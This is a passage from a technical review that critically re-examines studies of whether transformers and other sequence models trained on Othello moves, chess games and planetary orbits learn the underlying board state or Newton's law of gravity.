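The Othello probe therefore mainly tests whether a fine-tuned network ignores the order of moves. This may be why the untrained transformer does so well. With random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the earlier moves, which produces something close to an unordered list of the squares played. The pre-trained networks' low scores are still a failure, since a learner that followed the board would also ignore the order. But they are very weak evidence about whether the networks represent the colours correctly.

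### A wrong board with the right moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on a million games to output the whole board. After each sequence of moves, they checked whether the predicted board was correct and whether it allowed the same legal moves as the true one. In their printed example, the network gets several squares wrong, but its board allows exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The Mamba networks had difficulty predicting complete boards throughout fine-tuning, but the legal moves on their predicted boards often matched those on the true boards.

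They conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next moves. For example, suppose a row ends with E5 empty, E6 theirs, and E7 and E8 mine. A move to E5 is legal because it encloses E6. If the network wrongly predicts that E8 is theirs, that move is still legal and no new move appears along the row. Pre-training would not have penalised this error at that moment, although it might matter later, when E8 becomes part of another line.

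The same example shows why this check needs a control. Many changes to a single disc leave the legal moves unchanged, so a board with a few random errors would sometimes pass too. To support the idea that the networks favour squares that matter for the next move, their errors must preserve the legal moves more often than the same number of random errors would.

The split of D-IB is weaker support than it seems. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves, and the other four networks' scores differ in the same direction. But the transformer's overall score is 0.624, almost the same as its score on pairs with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the total. The boards in those few pairs are probably also unusually similar, so similarity alone could produce the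 gap, as distance could on the line.

### Pre-training helps on real questions about the board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board after every move. "Majority tiles" is whether black or white has more discs, "board balance" is whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and "edge balance" concerns black's discs along the edge. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the untrained copy first and the pre-trained network second. For comparison, the second column gives the extra agreement used for the line, in percentage points. A learner that follows the state scores 50.

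| Network | Extra agreement | Majority tiles | Board balance | Edge balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 11, 21 | 75.5, 79.2 | 80.6, 85.6 | 81.6, 96.4 |
| LSTM | 6, 9 | 78.6, 90.1 | 86.4, 92.7 | 95.3, 98.2 |
| Transformer | 28, 16 | 75.4, 95.6 | 85.5, 96.5 | 96.7, 99.6 |
| Mamba | 12, 21 | 81.6, 93.7 | 88.8, 93.1 | 95.2, 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 18, 17 | 82.1, 97.0 | 89.1, 97.6 | 96.9, 99.5 |

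Pre-training improved every network on every question. It cut the transformer's error rate on majority tiles from 24.6% to 4.4%, although the same transformer did worse on the probe after pre-training.

Majority tiles is in one way the better test of a board model, because the network has to use the colours of the tiles as well as which squares are occupied. Pre-training on only legal moves must therefore have given the transformer information about colours that it could readily use for another task. This agrees with the results of probes and interventions on Othello-GPT.

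The two experiments differ in their labels as well as their inputs. The three questions can be answered by adding up discs on the board, while the probe labels each board by a coin toss, unrelated to the position. The questions also provide a label after every move, which probably means far more labels than the probe's 100. A network can encode the board well and still fail to use that encoding when given only a few arbitrary labels. The probe may therefore be a reasonable guide to what happens with very little data, but a poor score is not evidence that pre-training taught the network nothing useful about the board.

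The correlations Vafa, Chang and colleagues report between probe scores and accuracy on these questions have the wrong sign, as discussed earlier, and come from only ten networks. With so few, two unrelated quantities have a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in 20. The 0.48 for majority tiles could therefore easily be due to chance, and the 0.65 for board balance is barely above 0.63. The 0.96 for edge balance depends on the untrained recurrent network, and its size falls to about 0.43 when that network is excluded.

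A fairer calculation replaces their ratio with the extra agreement, which noise does not inflate. The correlations with accuracy are then about 0.00, 0.06 and 0.32. These are not evidence that better probe scores go with worse performance, but they do not support the claimed link either. Ten networks of five designs, half of them untrained, are too few to establish that link.

### Chess: finding a piece and moving it

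Chess has difficulties that Othello lacks. Pieces move in six ways and can leave the board, and a player in check must get out of it. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 high-quality games and tested it on 1,000 positions, each between 51 and 100 moves into a game.

Researchers found a way to read piece locations from a chess network's own output, without a separate classifier. During training, they added a letter for the type of piece to a random 15% of moves. At test time, they gave the network an ordinary game followed by a single letter, such as N for knight, and checked the next token. The answer was correct if it was the square of a knight that the player could move. The network was correct for 100% of the pieces that the player moved next in the actual game and 99.6% of the others tested.

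The same network nearly always located pieces correctly, but it was worse at moving them legally. When the researchers named the square of the piece the player actually moved, the network gave a legal destination 97.0% of the time. For other movable pieces, this fell to 93.1%. Part of the reason may be that the network had learned from sensible moves, and players rarely had a sensible move for the other pieces.

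Limiting the transformer's attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, also made it less accurate. With 50,000 training games, the share of its predicted destinations that were legal for the piece that actually moved fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. A chess player needs to know only the current position, but a network that receives only moves has to reconstruct that position from the game's history.

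In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen later examined the activations of networks trained on game records to see whether they represent the board and the players' skill. That work and the experiments of Toshniwal and colleagues seemed to show that chess networks learn a largely correct model of the game. Neither settles whether a network would follow the rules against an opponent trying to make it break them.

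### An opponent that provokes illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built such an opponent. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history that leaves at least one legal move. Let s be a history, W(s) the set of legal moves after it and m(s) the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s with W(s) not empty.

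Soundness requires less than recovering the whole game, because a sound model may ignore most legal moves. On the five-position line, a program that always outputs "stay" is sound. Soundness is therefore not enough for a world model, though any model that lacks it has failed to learn the rules exactly. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker requirement partly because of earlier theoretical results. These show that no method can learn from examples alone to produce all and only the valid sequences of every language of this kind, but that learning to produce only valid ones is possible under reasonable assumptions.

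The definition also has practical advantages. It needs no probability threshold, because it uses only the move the model plays, and it allows worlds with infinitely many states. Testing can disprove soundness with one illegal reply, but it cannot prove soundness, however many replies are legal.

In the experiments, the opponent plays White and the network plays Black. The opponent makes only legal moves, and chooses each one by looking one reply ahead:

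a* = the a in W(s) that maximises [ max over b not in W(sa) of M(b | sa) ]

Here sa is the history after White plays a, and M(b | sa) is the probability the network then gives to reply b. If the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one white move and 30% after another, White plays the second move. In a variant, White maximises the total probability of all illegal replies instead.

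Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers of the same design, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three of the datasets consist of random legal games. The other three are expert games from the Millionbase collection, games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White, and human games from the website Lichess.

One training objective is ordinary next-token prediction. In another, called the probability distribution objective, the network learns to give equal probability to every legal starting square and then to every legal destination, so it is taught the rules much more directly. Each objective was combined with a further task, in which a linear probe was trained alongside the network to read the board from its last layer.

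Each network played 1,000 games that began with different ten-move openings from its training data. The table shows the share of games in which it made an illegal reply against the variant that uses total probability. The second column shows the share of moves that were legal in ordinary test games, for the networks trained only on next tokens.

| Training games | Ordinary legal moves | Next token | Next token and board | All legal moves | All legal moves and board |
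|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 66.1% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 41.7% | 95.1% | 94.7% |

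None of the 24 networks is sound, and the next-token test does not predict how far they fall short. The networks trained on 10 million random games and on Lichess are almost equally accurate in ordinary play, but the opponent beat the first in nearly every game and the second in about half. Balogh and Jelasity found the same overall pattern in 24 more networks based on the LLaMA design, and when the networks drew their replies at random from their most probable tokens.

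Some of the failures in the last two columns have more to do with the length of the game than with the rules. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board. But networks of this design use a learned label for each place in the sequence, and the labels for later places were never trained, so even a network that represented the board perfectly might fail there. The LLaMA networks, which encode place differently, could still play some legal moves beyond 150.

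### Random games did not help here

In Othello, the network trained on random games was far more robust than the one trained on championship games. In chess, where the datasets were closer in size, next-token training gave the opposite result. Against an opponent playing random moves, the network trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for the Lichess network. When the networks were trained on 500,000 games of either kind, the strong opponent won almost every time.

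Part of the gap comes from the length of the games. Against the random opponent, the random-game network's games lasted about 107 moves and the Lichess network's about 50, so the Lichess network had fewer chances to make a mistake. Its games were presumably shorter because a network that imitates competent players soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. But the random-game network also failed more often per reply, about 1.3 times per 100 replies compared with about 0.4 for the Lichess network.

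Another part comes from what the test measures. A network trained on random games has to spread its probability over all the legal moves. Its average uncertainty is like a choice among about 33 equally likely moves, compared with about five for the Lichess network. When each legal move has only about 3%, an illegal move needs little more than that to come first. It would need much more in a network that gives most of its probability to one strong move. Soundness depends only on the top move, so it favours networks trained on purposeful play. Balogh and Jelasity's comparison of the legal moves with all moves that a network gives at least 1% has the opposite bias. It penalises networks trained on purposeful play for giving bad but legal moves little probability, so the random-game networks agree better with the rules.

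The comparison is further complicated by false endings, which count as failures too. In these, the network outputs the end-of-game marker before the game is over. Against the version of the opponent that looks for the single most probable illegal reply, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. About 70% of games in the Lichess data end early, mostly because someone resigns, so an early end can be a good prediction of the record even though it breaks the rules. When White played the moves that the Lichess network ranked highest, false endings occurred in 21.2% of games and illegal moves in 3.0%.

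The Lichess network's relative success also depends on familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games with random openings that were not in the network's training data. The single-reply opponent had won about 38.5% of games from familiar openings, but it won 66.7% after 20 random moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Longer openings also start the contest later in the game, when positions may be harder to track, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole rise. Still, the network is clearly not reliable in every legal position. Its good moves keep the game close to the kind of play it has learned, where the opponent wins less often.

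Training on random games therefore did not make chess networks sounder, although it may have taught them more of the legal moves. Networks trained on random games, and those trained to predict all legal moves, mostly made illegal moves with the king, while those trained on the large human and engine datasets to predict the next token had more trouble with pawns.

### Does the decoded chess board affect the moves?

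Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe reads from a chess network influences the network's replies. If it does, moves that increase the probe's error should also make the replies worse. They built an opponent that chose the legal move that made the probe's error largest. The probe did become less accurate, but the opponent was weak. It beat the network trained on next tokens from 10 million random games 54.1% of the time, less often than random moves did, and the corresponding Lichess network only about 6% of the time.

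Training the network and the probe together did not help either. With 10 million random games, it raised the share of squares that the probe read correctly from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves in ordinary games and the failure rate against the strong opponent stayed the same. The resulting network resembles the one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagined, which encodes the state without using it. This is also a reason for caution about benchmarks that score networks on predicting the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to predict the complete state after every move in 10 million games, to compare how well different architectures update a state. A high score would show that an architecture can track a chess position when trained to report it, but not that it would use the position to choose moves.

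If a mistaken board caused the illegal moves that the probe-confusing opponent provoked, most of those moves should be legal on the board that the probe reads. For the three large datasets, only 14% to 19% were legal on that board when the networks were trained on next tokens alone, and only 2% to 5% when the probe was trained jointly. In most cases, then, the decoded board was good enough to rule out the move that the network played. For the networks trained on 500,000 games, the share was 26% to 58%, so a mistaken board remains a plausible cause of many of their illegal moves.

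The last piece of evidence concerns gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase an error. Balogh and Jelasity found that the gradient for the next-token error was nearly at right angles to the gradient for the probe's error in all 24 networks. They infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations. This is weak support, because two random directions in a space of 768 activations are nearly always close to a right angle. The errors also have different sources, since even a network that represents the board perfectly cannot predict which legal move a player will choose, so their gradients need not point in the same direction.

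From these results, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of the networks. The Othello experiments tested this more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, changed the board encoded inside the network and found that its predicted moves changed to match. Balogh and Jelasity changed the moves the network received and observed how its replies varied with the probe's errors. They never altered the encoded board while keeping the game the same.

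The chess study also read the board only from the last layer. By that point, a network may already have used a board encoded in its middle layers to work out the legal moves, and the last layer could hold only a leftover copy. Disrupting the probe's reading of that copy would then have little effect on the moves, even if the network had relied on the board earlier. The Othello interventions began in earlier layers and continued through later ones, so the network could compute its moves from the altered board. The chess study's probes also labelled pieces as white or black. That labelling had hidden the simple encoding in Othello-GPT, but the chess probes were still about as accurate as Karvonen's.

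The chess results therefore show that a network can represent the board accurately in its last layer and still play illegal moves. They don't show whether the board representations in its middle layers affect its moves. One could test this by changing a piece in the board represented in the middle layers of one of these networks, without changing the game record, and checking whether the network's move becomes legal for the altered position.

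## Orbits: accurate positions without the law of gravity

Othello and chess networks need some record of the board to predict legal moves reliably. A network that predicts the positions of planets may not need the law of gravity, because astronomers could predict those positions long before anyone had a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues drew on this history for their third testbed, asking whether a transformer that can predict orbits, as Johannes Kepler could, has also learned Isaac Newton's law of gravity.

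### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the ellipse's half-length. These rules determine the planet's position at any time. Let a be the half-length, e the eccentricity (0 for a circle), T the period and t the time since the planet was closest to the sun. One solves Kepler's equation for the angle E and then computes the coordinates, measured from the sun:

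E − e sin E = 2πt/T

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E

Neither a force nor a mass appears in these formulas. Newton's law of gravitation, published later in the century, gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant. Since force equals mass times acceleration, one can compute a planet's acceleration from its position, update its velocity and position over a short interval, and repeat.

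When only two bodies interact, Kepler's and Newton's methods give the same orbit. For a light planet circling a star of mass M at radius r with period T, the acceleration v²/r must equal GM/r², and the speed v is 2πr/T. Together these give T² = 4π²r³/(GM), which is Kepler's rule for the period. Newton's method is needed when several bodies pull on one another, or when the question is about something other than position, such as force.

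In their simulations, Vafa, Chang and colleagues left out the forces between planets, which are tiny compared with the star's pull. Every planet therefore follows an exact ellipse, and nothing in the training data favours Newton's method over Kepler's. The researchers describe the simulation in terms of Newton's laws in the main text, but they report in the appendix that they obtained the trajectories by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's exact position at any time without calculating its earlier positions.

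The state in this test consists of the masses of a planet and its star, two coordinates of relative position and two components of relative velocity. The network receives only positions, so it would have to infer the velocity from successive positions and the star's mass from how sharply the path bends. Apart from the planet's mass, Kepler's quantities contain the same information, because the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the period and the planet's place on the ellipse determine the other five numbers and vice versa. A network that had learned only Kepler's description could therefore map histories to the correct states, so a separate test is needed to show whether it has learned the force.

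### How accurate the predictions are

Each simulated system has one to ten planets, whose elliptical orbits have half-lengths between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Stars have between half and five times the sun's mass, and planets between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of it. A training sequence starts with a token for the time interval, either a week or six months, and then lists 1,000 positions from one system at that interval. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 AU and used one token per bin. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences, which contained 20 billion tokens.

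On new systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The table shows the published mean squared errors and, in brackets, the typical error per coordinate that each implies.

| Prediction | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 7.5 × 10⁻² (13.7 AU) | 5.5 × 10⁻² (11.8 AU) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ (18.6 AU) |
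| Previous position | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ (0.54 AU) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ (0.59 AU) | 4.0 × 10⁻² (10.1 AU) |
| Transformer | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ (0.007 AU) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ (0.006 AU) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ (0.31 AU) |

The bracketed values assume that the researchers divided all coordinates by 50 AU before computing the errors. The published table has no units, but the errors cannot be in square AU. Each bin is 0.014 AU wide, so rounding alone would produce a squared error of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ square AU, about 900 times the transformer's published error at one step. A planet 20 AU from a star of average mass also moves about 1.2 AU in six months, which is consistent with a typical error of 0.54 AU in the second row, over both interval lengths, but not with the 0.011 AU it would be if the published number were in square AU.

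With this correction, the transformer's prediction of the next position is off by about half a bin, or a million kilometres. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these forecasts start from step 50 or step 500, and the error at 100 steps is very uncertain.

The transformer's R² is less impressive than it looks, because in the same table a program that always predicts that the planet has not moved has an R² of about 0.998 one step ahead. As with "stay" on the five-position line, this program's score is high because the task is easy to get nearly right. The transformer's typical error is almost 80 times smaller than the program's, which is better evidence of skill.

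### Learning simple functions of the state

The first of the three tests is the inductive bias probe. It used 100 sets of 100 labels, where each label was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state. The transformer did badly, with a curve far from the oracle's 45-degree line.

This result is little evidence about gravity, because the labels involve no force. Its interpretation depends on the units of the state. If the researchers used AU and solar masses, positions reach tens of units while a planet's mass is at most 0.001, so the labels are close to weighted sums of the planet's coordinates and velocity. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could learn these sums, so the failure would suggest a problem with how the network represents positions. If the researchers first rescaled all six numbers to the same spread, the planet's mass would affect the labels as much as any other number, and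 the network could not determine it.

Unlike in the discrete worlds, the probe's score for orbits depends on how one describes the state, because a weighted sum of position and velocity is a complicated function of the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. A network that generalised smoothly from Kepler's quantities would also depart from the oracle's line.

### Predicting the force on eight planets

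In the second test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the force vector on each of the eight planets of our solar system. They labelled a random 1% of the observations, about ten per planet, and trained for up to 10,000 steps. The transformer predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

The oracle was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the force at a new point by combining the forces at the two labelled points whose true states are closest to it. Its predictions were good, so the labels were sufficient for a model with access to the true state.

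The researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence has length 1. Both masses then cancel, and the correct answer is an arrow pointing at the sun with length (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the sun. For the Earth, this length never falls below about 0.93. A program that always drew an arrow of length 1 towards the sun would do well on most of the planets, because their orbits are nearly circular. The network's failure here is the clearest of the three, because the task hardly requires the inverse-square law and the inputs contain everything needed. However, it is a failure of the fine-tuned network, since the researchers adjusted all 109 million weights to fit about 80 labels.

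### Turning predictions into a formula

The third test asks what law the network's force predictions follow. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that reproduces a table of numbers, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher makes a table with one row per observation, containing the inputs (here m₁, m₂ and r) and the network's predicted force.
2. The researcher chooses the building blocks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues allowed addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential function and the inverse 1/x, with at most 20 pieces in a formula.
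3. The program generates random formulas, keeps those that fit best, and makes new ones by replacing parts, recombining them and adjusting constants.
4. It picks a formula that fits well for its length.

PySR, the program they used, scores each formula by how much accuracy it gains over the previous, simpler candidate per unit of added complexity. Apart from the constant, Newton's law needs only eight pieces: m₁ × m₂ × inverse(r × r).

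For this test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each and tested it on 1,000 others. They then ran the regression on five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies. In the results below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's, and each formula gives the predicted force up to a constant factor.

| Sample | Formula |
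|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these equations resembles Newton's law, but the regression on the oracle's predictions recovered it for all five samples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

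The appendix undermines that conclusion. Each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Random draws from one set contain the same mixture of systems, so there is no reason to expect the network to behave differently on each. The variation more likely comes from the regression. When no short formula fits well, many fit about equally badly, and the search returns one of them by chance.

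The formulas also make the failure look stranger than it is. With masses in solar units, 2.19 m₁ is never more than about 0.002, so the second formula gives a force that is constant to within a few parts in a million. In the third and fourth, the planet's mass appears as 1/m₁, which is at least 1,000, so the sine changes wildly between planets of nearly equal mass. Sines of such large numbers can look like noise. If the search had been limited to the four arithmetic operations, it would have returned simpler wrong formulas. The choice of operations did not cause the failure, since the search found the true law for the oracle using the same set.

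The remaining result is that no simple formula in the two masses and the distance describes the network's predictions. This could happen even if the network had learned the inverse-square law. Suppose its predicted force fell exactly as 1/r² along every orbit but was wrong by a different factor for each planet. A regression over many planets would then fail to find a simple formula, even though the predicted force times r² would stay constant within each orbit. Whether this could have happened depends on what an orbit reveals about the planet's mass.

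### A mass that the orbit does not reveal

For a light planet of mass m orbiting a star of mass M, Newton's second law and his law of gravitation give

m × acceleration = G M m / r²

The planet's mass appears on both sides and cancels:

acceleration = G M / r²

Two planets that start from the same place at the same velocity therefore follow the same path, even if one has 10,000 times the mass of the other, as is possible in these simulations. The force on the heavier planet is 10,000 times larger, but even a physicist who knew Newton's law could not calculate either force from any amount of data on the path alone.

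A planet also pulls on its star, and one could infer the planet's mass from the star's small movement. The researchers treat this movement as negligible. Even if the data included it, the shift would be only 0.0002 AU, about one seventieth of a bin, for a planet with a hundred-thousandth of the sun's mass, 20 AU from a star like the sun.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues allowed for this by adding two labelled points from every test sequence to the fine-tuning data. Along one orbit, both masses are constant and only the distance changes, so a single known force F₁ at distance r₁ fixes all the others:

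F(r) = F₁ (r₁/r)²

This makes the answers available in principle, but the network does not receive F₁ as an input. The label is provided only during fine-tuning, so the network would later have to identify each of the 1,000 test systems from its orbit and retrieve the right factor from its weights. The test therefore measures memory for 1,000 arbitrary numbers as well as whether the network has learned the law. A test that supplied the planet's mass, or used acceleration as the target instead of force, would not require this memorisation.

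The oracle has a much easier task. It stores every label, and it is given the true state, which includes the planet's mass. The researchers also kept only the 5,000 test points whose states were closest to those in the training data, using the same kind of distance by which the oracle finds its neighbours. They did this so that the transformer would not have to extrapolate far, but it especially suits a nearest-neighbour model. Such a model can return forces close to the labelled ones without using any physics, and the regression then finds Newton's law because the labels obey it. The oracle therefore shows that the regression can find the law in the labels, but not how well a learner that knew the law would do from positions alone.

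The training error may have made the forces harder for the network to learn. Over the ranges in the simulation, the largest force is about two billion times the smallest. If the network minimises squared error, as the way the researchers chose the best checkpoint suggests, a few heavy planets close to massive stars account for almost all of the error it is trained to reduce. Its predictions for most of the other planets can be wrong by a factor of 100 with little effect on the total.

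### Two bodies of similar mass

In a second run, the researchers trained a transformer on ten million pairs of bodies, each with a mass between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and gave positions relative to the pair's centre of mass. Both masses can then be calculated from the orbit. The heavier body stays closer to the centre of mass, so the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses. In units of years, AU and solar masses, the period gives their sum, because T² = a³/(m₁ + m₂).

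They also made the probe easier by labelling two points in each sequence and testing the network on the rest of the same sequence. The results were still poor, and the points again lay away from the oracle's line. Symbolic regression on the predicted forces returned

F ∝ m₁ / exp(r)

This formula is wrong, but less absurd than the five earlier ones. Its force grows with one of the masses and falls with distance, but doesn't depend on the other mass and falls much too fast. Between 1 and 10 AU, it shrinks by a factor of about 8,000, while the true force shrinks by a factor of 100.

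The second run best answers the objection about mass, since the failure persists where both masses can be determined from the orbit. But such light bodies move slowly, and the other settings were unchanged. A pair with a combined mass of 0.01 and a separation of 20 AU takes about 900 years to complete one orbit. In ten years of weekly observations, its path departs from a straight line by about 0.01 AU, which is less than one bin. In many of the weekly sequences, the acceleration is therefore barely detectable, and the network needs it to infer the sum of the masses. The sequences with six-month intervals are long enough to show the acceleration.

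### A network that did recover the law

A network with the right structure can recover Newton's law from orbits. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on the real positions and velocities of 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its model is a graph network, which treats each body as a point and computes an interaction for every pair. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) had pointed out that these pairwise interactions correspond to forces, and their sum to the net force.

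Lemos and colleagues made the correspondence exact. A small neural network f computes the interaction between bodies i and j from their displacement and from one adjustable number per body, v. The model then predicts

acceleration of i = (sum over j of f_ij) / v_i, with f_ji = −f_ij

Dividing by v_i imposes Newton's second law, with v_i as the mass. The minus sign imposes his third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Training adjusts f and the 31 values of v (with the sun's fixed at 1) until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones.

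The researchers then ran PySR on f alone, using 500 examples and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. They replaced f with this formula and refitted the masses, which cut the average error in the masses from about 9% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

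Their results show the problem of unidentifiable mass in real planets. The planets and moons in these data pull on one another, so a body's mass can be inferred from how it moves its neighbours. The estimates were good for bodies that strongly affect others and poor for those that hardly do, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Lemos and colleagues give the same explanation as above, that a body's mass cancels from its own acceleration.

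Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into their model, so that forces act between pairs of bodies, add up, and are divided by mass to give acceleration. They then found from the data how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. The transformer had no such laws built in. Vafa, Chang and colleagues draw roughly this contrast, but the studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that it explains the transformer's failure. The transformer had to predict positions up to six months ahead, whereas Lemos and colleagues trained directly on accelerations. Their data included forces between planets, and they used logarithms of distances and a relative error so that weak forces counted as much as strong ones. They also applied the regression to a part of the network that they had designed to be a force, so they did not need fine-tuning.

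Keivan (2026, talk slides) compared architectures more closely by training five small networks, each with about 37,000 weights, on the same simulated three-body data. A graph network with pairwise messages performed more than ten times better than the others, including a transformer. This supports the idea that pairwise structure helps when bodies do pull on one another, although the comparison tested prediction rather than the recovery of a law.

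### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test was at fault. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and used a linear probe to look for the force in its activations before any fine-tuning. They compared the probe with several other ways of predicting the force, using 50 test sets whose physical settings lay outside the pre-training range.

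| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the pre-trained network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

They think this happens because full fine-tuning overwrites what the network learned in pre-training. The later layers changed most, and information about speed and distance became harder to read from them, while information about mass did not. They also found that the star's mass was exactly 1 throughout the fine-tuning data, although it varied widely in pre-training. Fine-tuning on such data doesn't require the network to track how the force depends on the star's mass. This criticism applies to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but not to the 10,000-system test as Vafa, Chang and colleagues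 describe it, where the stars' masses varied.

The drop from 0.91 to 0.05 is strong evidence that a network can contain information about force that fine-tuning fails to use, but the cause is less certain. In their fluid experiments, Internò and colleagues trained the probes on the varied pre-training data. If they did the same for orbits, the probe had better labels than the fine-tuned network, and some of the gap comes from that difference. The loss of information they measured is also too modest to call "erasure", as they do. In the neurons that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15.

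A correlation of 0.91 is also not evidence that the pre-trained network uses Newton's law. The probe cannot have read the masses of light planets from their orbits, so what it found must be close to the acceleration. Any network that predicts the next position accurately has some use for that quantity, because for short intervals the acceleration follows from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / interval²

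A network that continued an ellipse by Kepler's rules would produce the same next position as one that used Newton's law, and one might read the same acceleration from it. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output and got a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law, the star's mass multiplies 1/r² instead of entering through a separate term, so this is at best a partial recovery of the law.

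Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original transformer failed and look for the cause in how it received coordinates during pre-training and how much of the past its input covered. Their version avoids the mass problem because they write the equation of motion without the planet's mass and set GM to 1 for every orbit, so the force they look for is the acceleration.

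## Orbits: how data format and context length change what is learned

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute the network's failure to learn the law of gravity to three choices in the original experiment. The network received coordinates cut into bins, it trained only on error-free histories, and its context, the stretch of the past it could use for a prediction, was a thousand positions long. They change these choices one at a time, in simpler worlds of their own. They report that with the first two changes, a network predicts orbits well by fitting ellipses, and with the third it computes forces.

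### Coordinates as unrelated symbols

Vafa, Chang and colleagues' network treated each of the 7,000 bins per coordinate as a separate token. Each token is represented by a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. An x-coordinate of 0.99 AU falls in bin 3,569 and one of 1.005 AU in bin 3,570. Before training, the embeddings of these two bins are no more alike than those of bins 3,569 and 12, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. The training objective gives little direct help, because it rewards probability on the right bin and penalises a wrong guess equally whether it is one bin away or 40 AU away.

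Liu, Sanborn and colleagues tested how much of the map the original network had learned by searching its embeddings for the weighted sum that best predicts each coordinate. The best sums had an R² of 0.86 for both x and y. Because the bins cover 100 AU evenly, this leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When they plotted a circular orbit with these sums, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

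They overstate the problem when they call a poor map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that a network that cannot work out distances cannot work out a force that depends on distance. The same network predicts the next position to within about half a bin, which it could hardly do without distinguishing neighbouring bins and representing which ones are adjacent. It must work out which bins are close together somewhere after the embeddings, in a form that one weighted sum of the embeddings misses. Inside a network of the same kind, Internò and colleagues also found a signal that correlated at 0.91 with the force. The poor map could still have hurt the original force tests, which supplied very few labels. If neighbouring bins have unrelated embeddings, a label at one position provides little information about the position next to it. Nobody has tested this by repeating those force tests with a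 better map.

### A law for the quality of the map

To find out when a good map forms, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on points from sine waves, which need only one coordinate. They varied the number of bins V from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens D from 6,400 to 102,400. The shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

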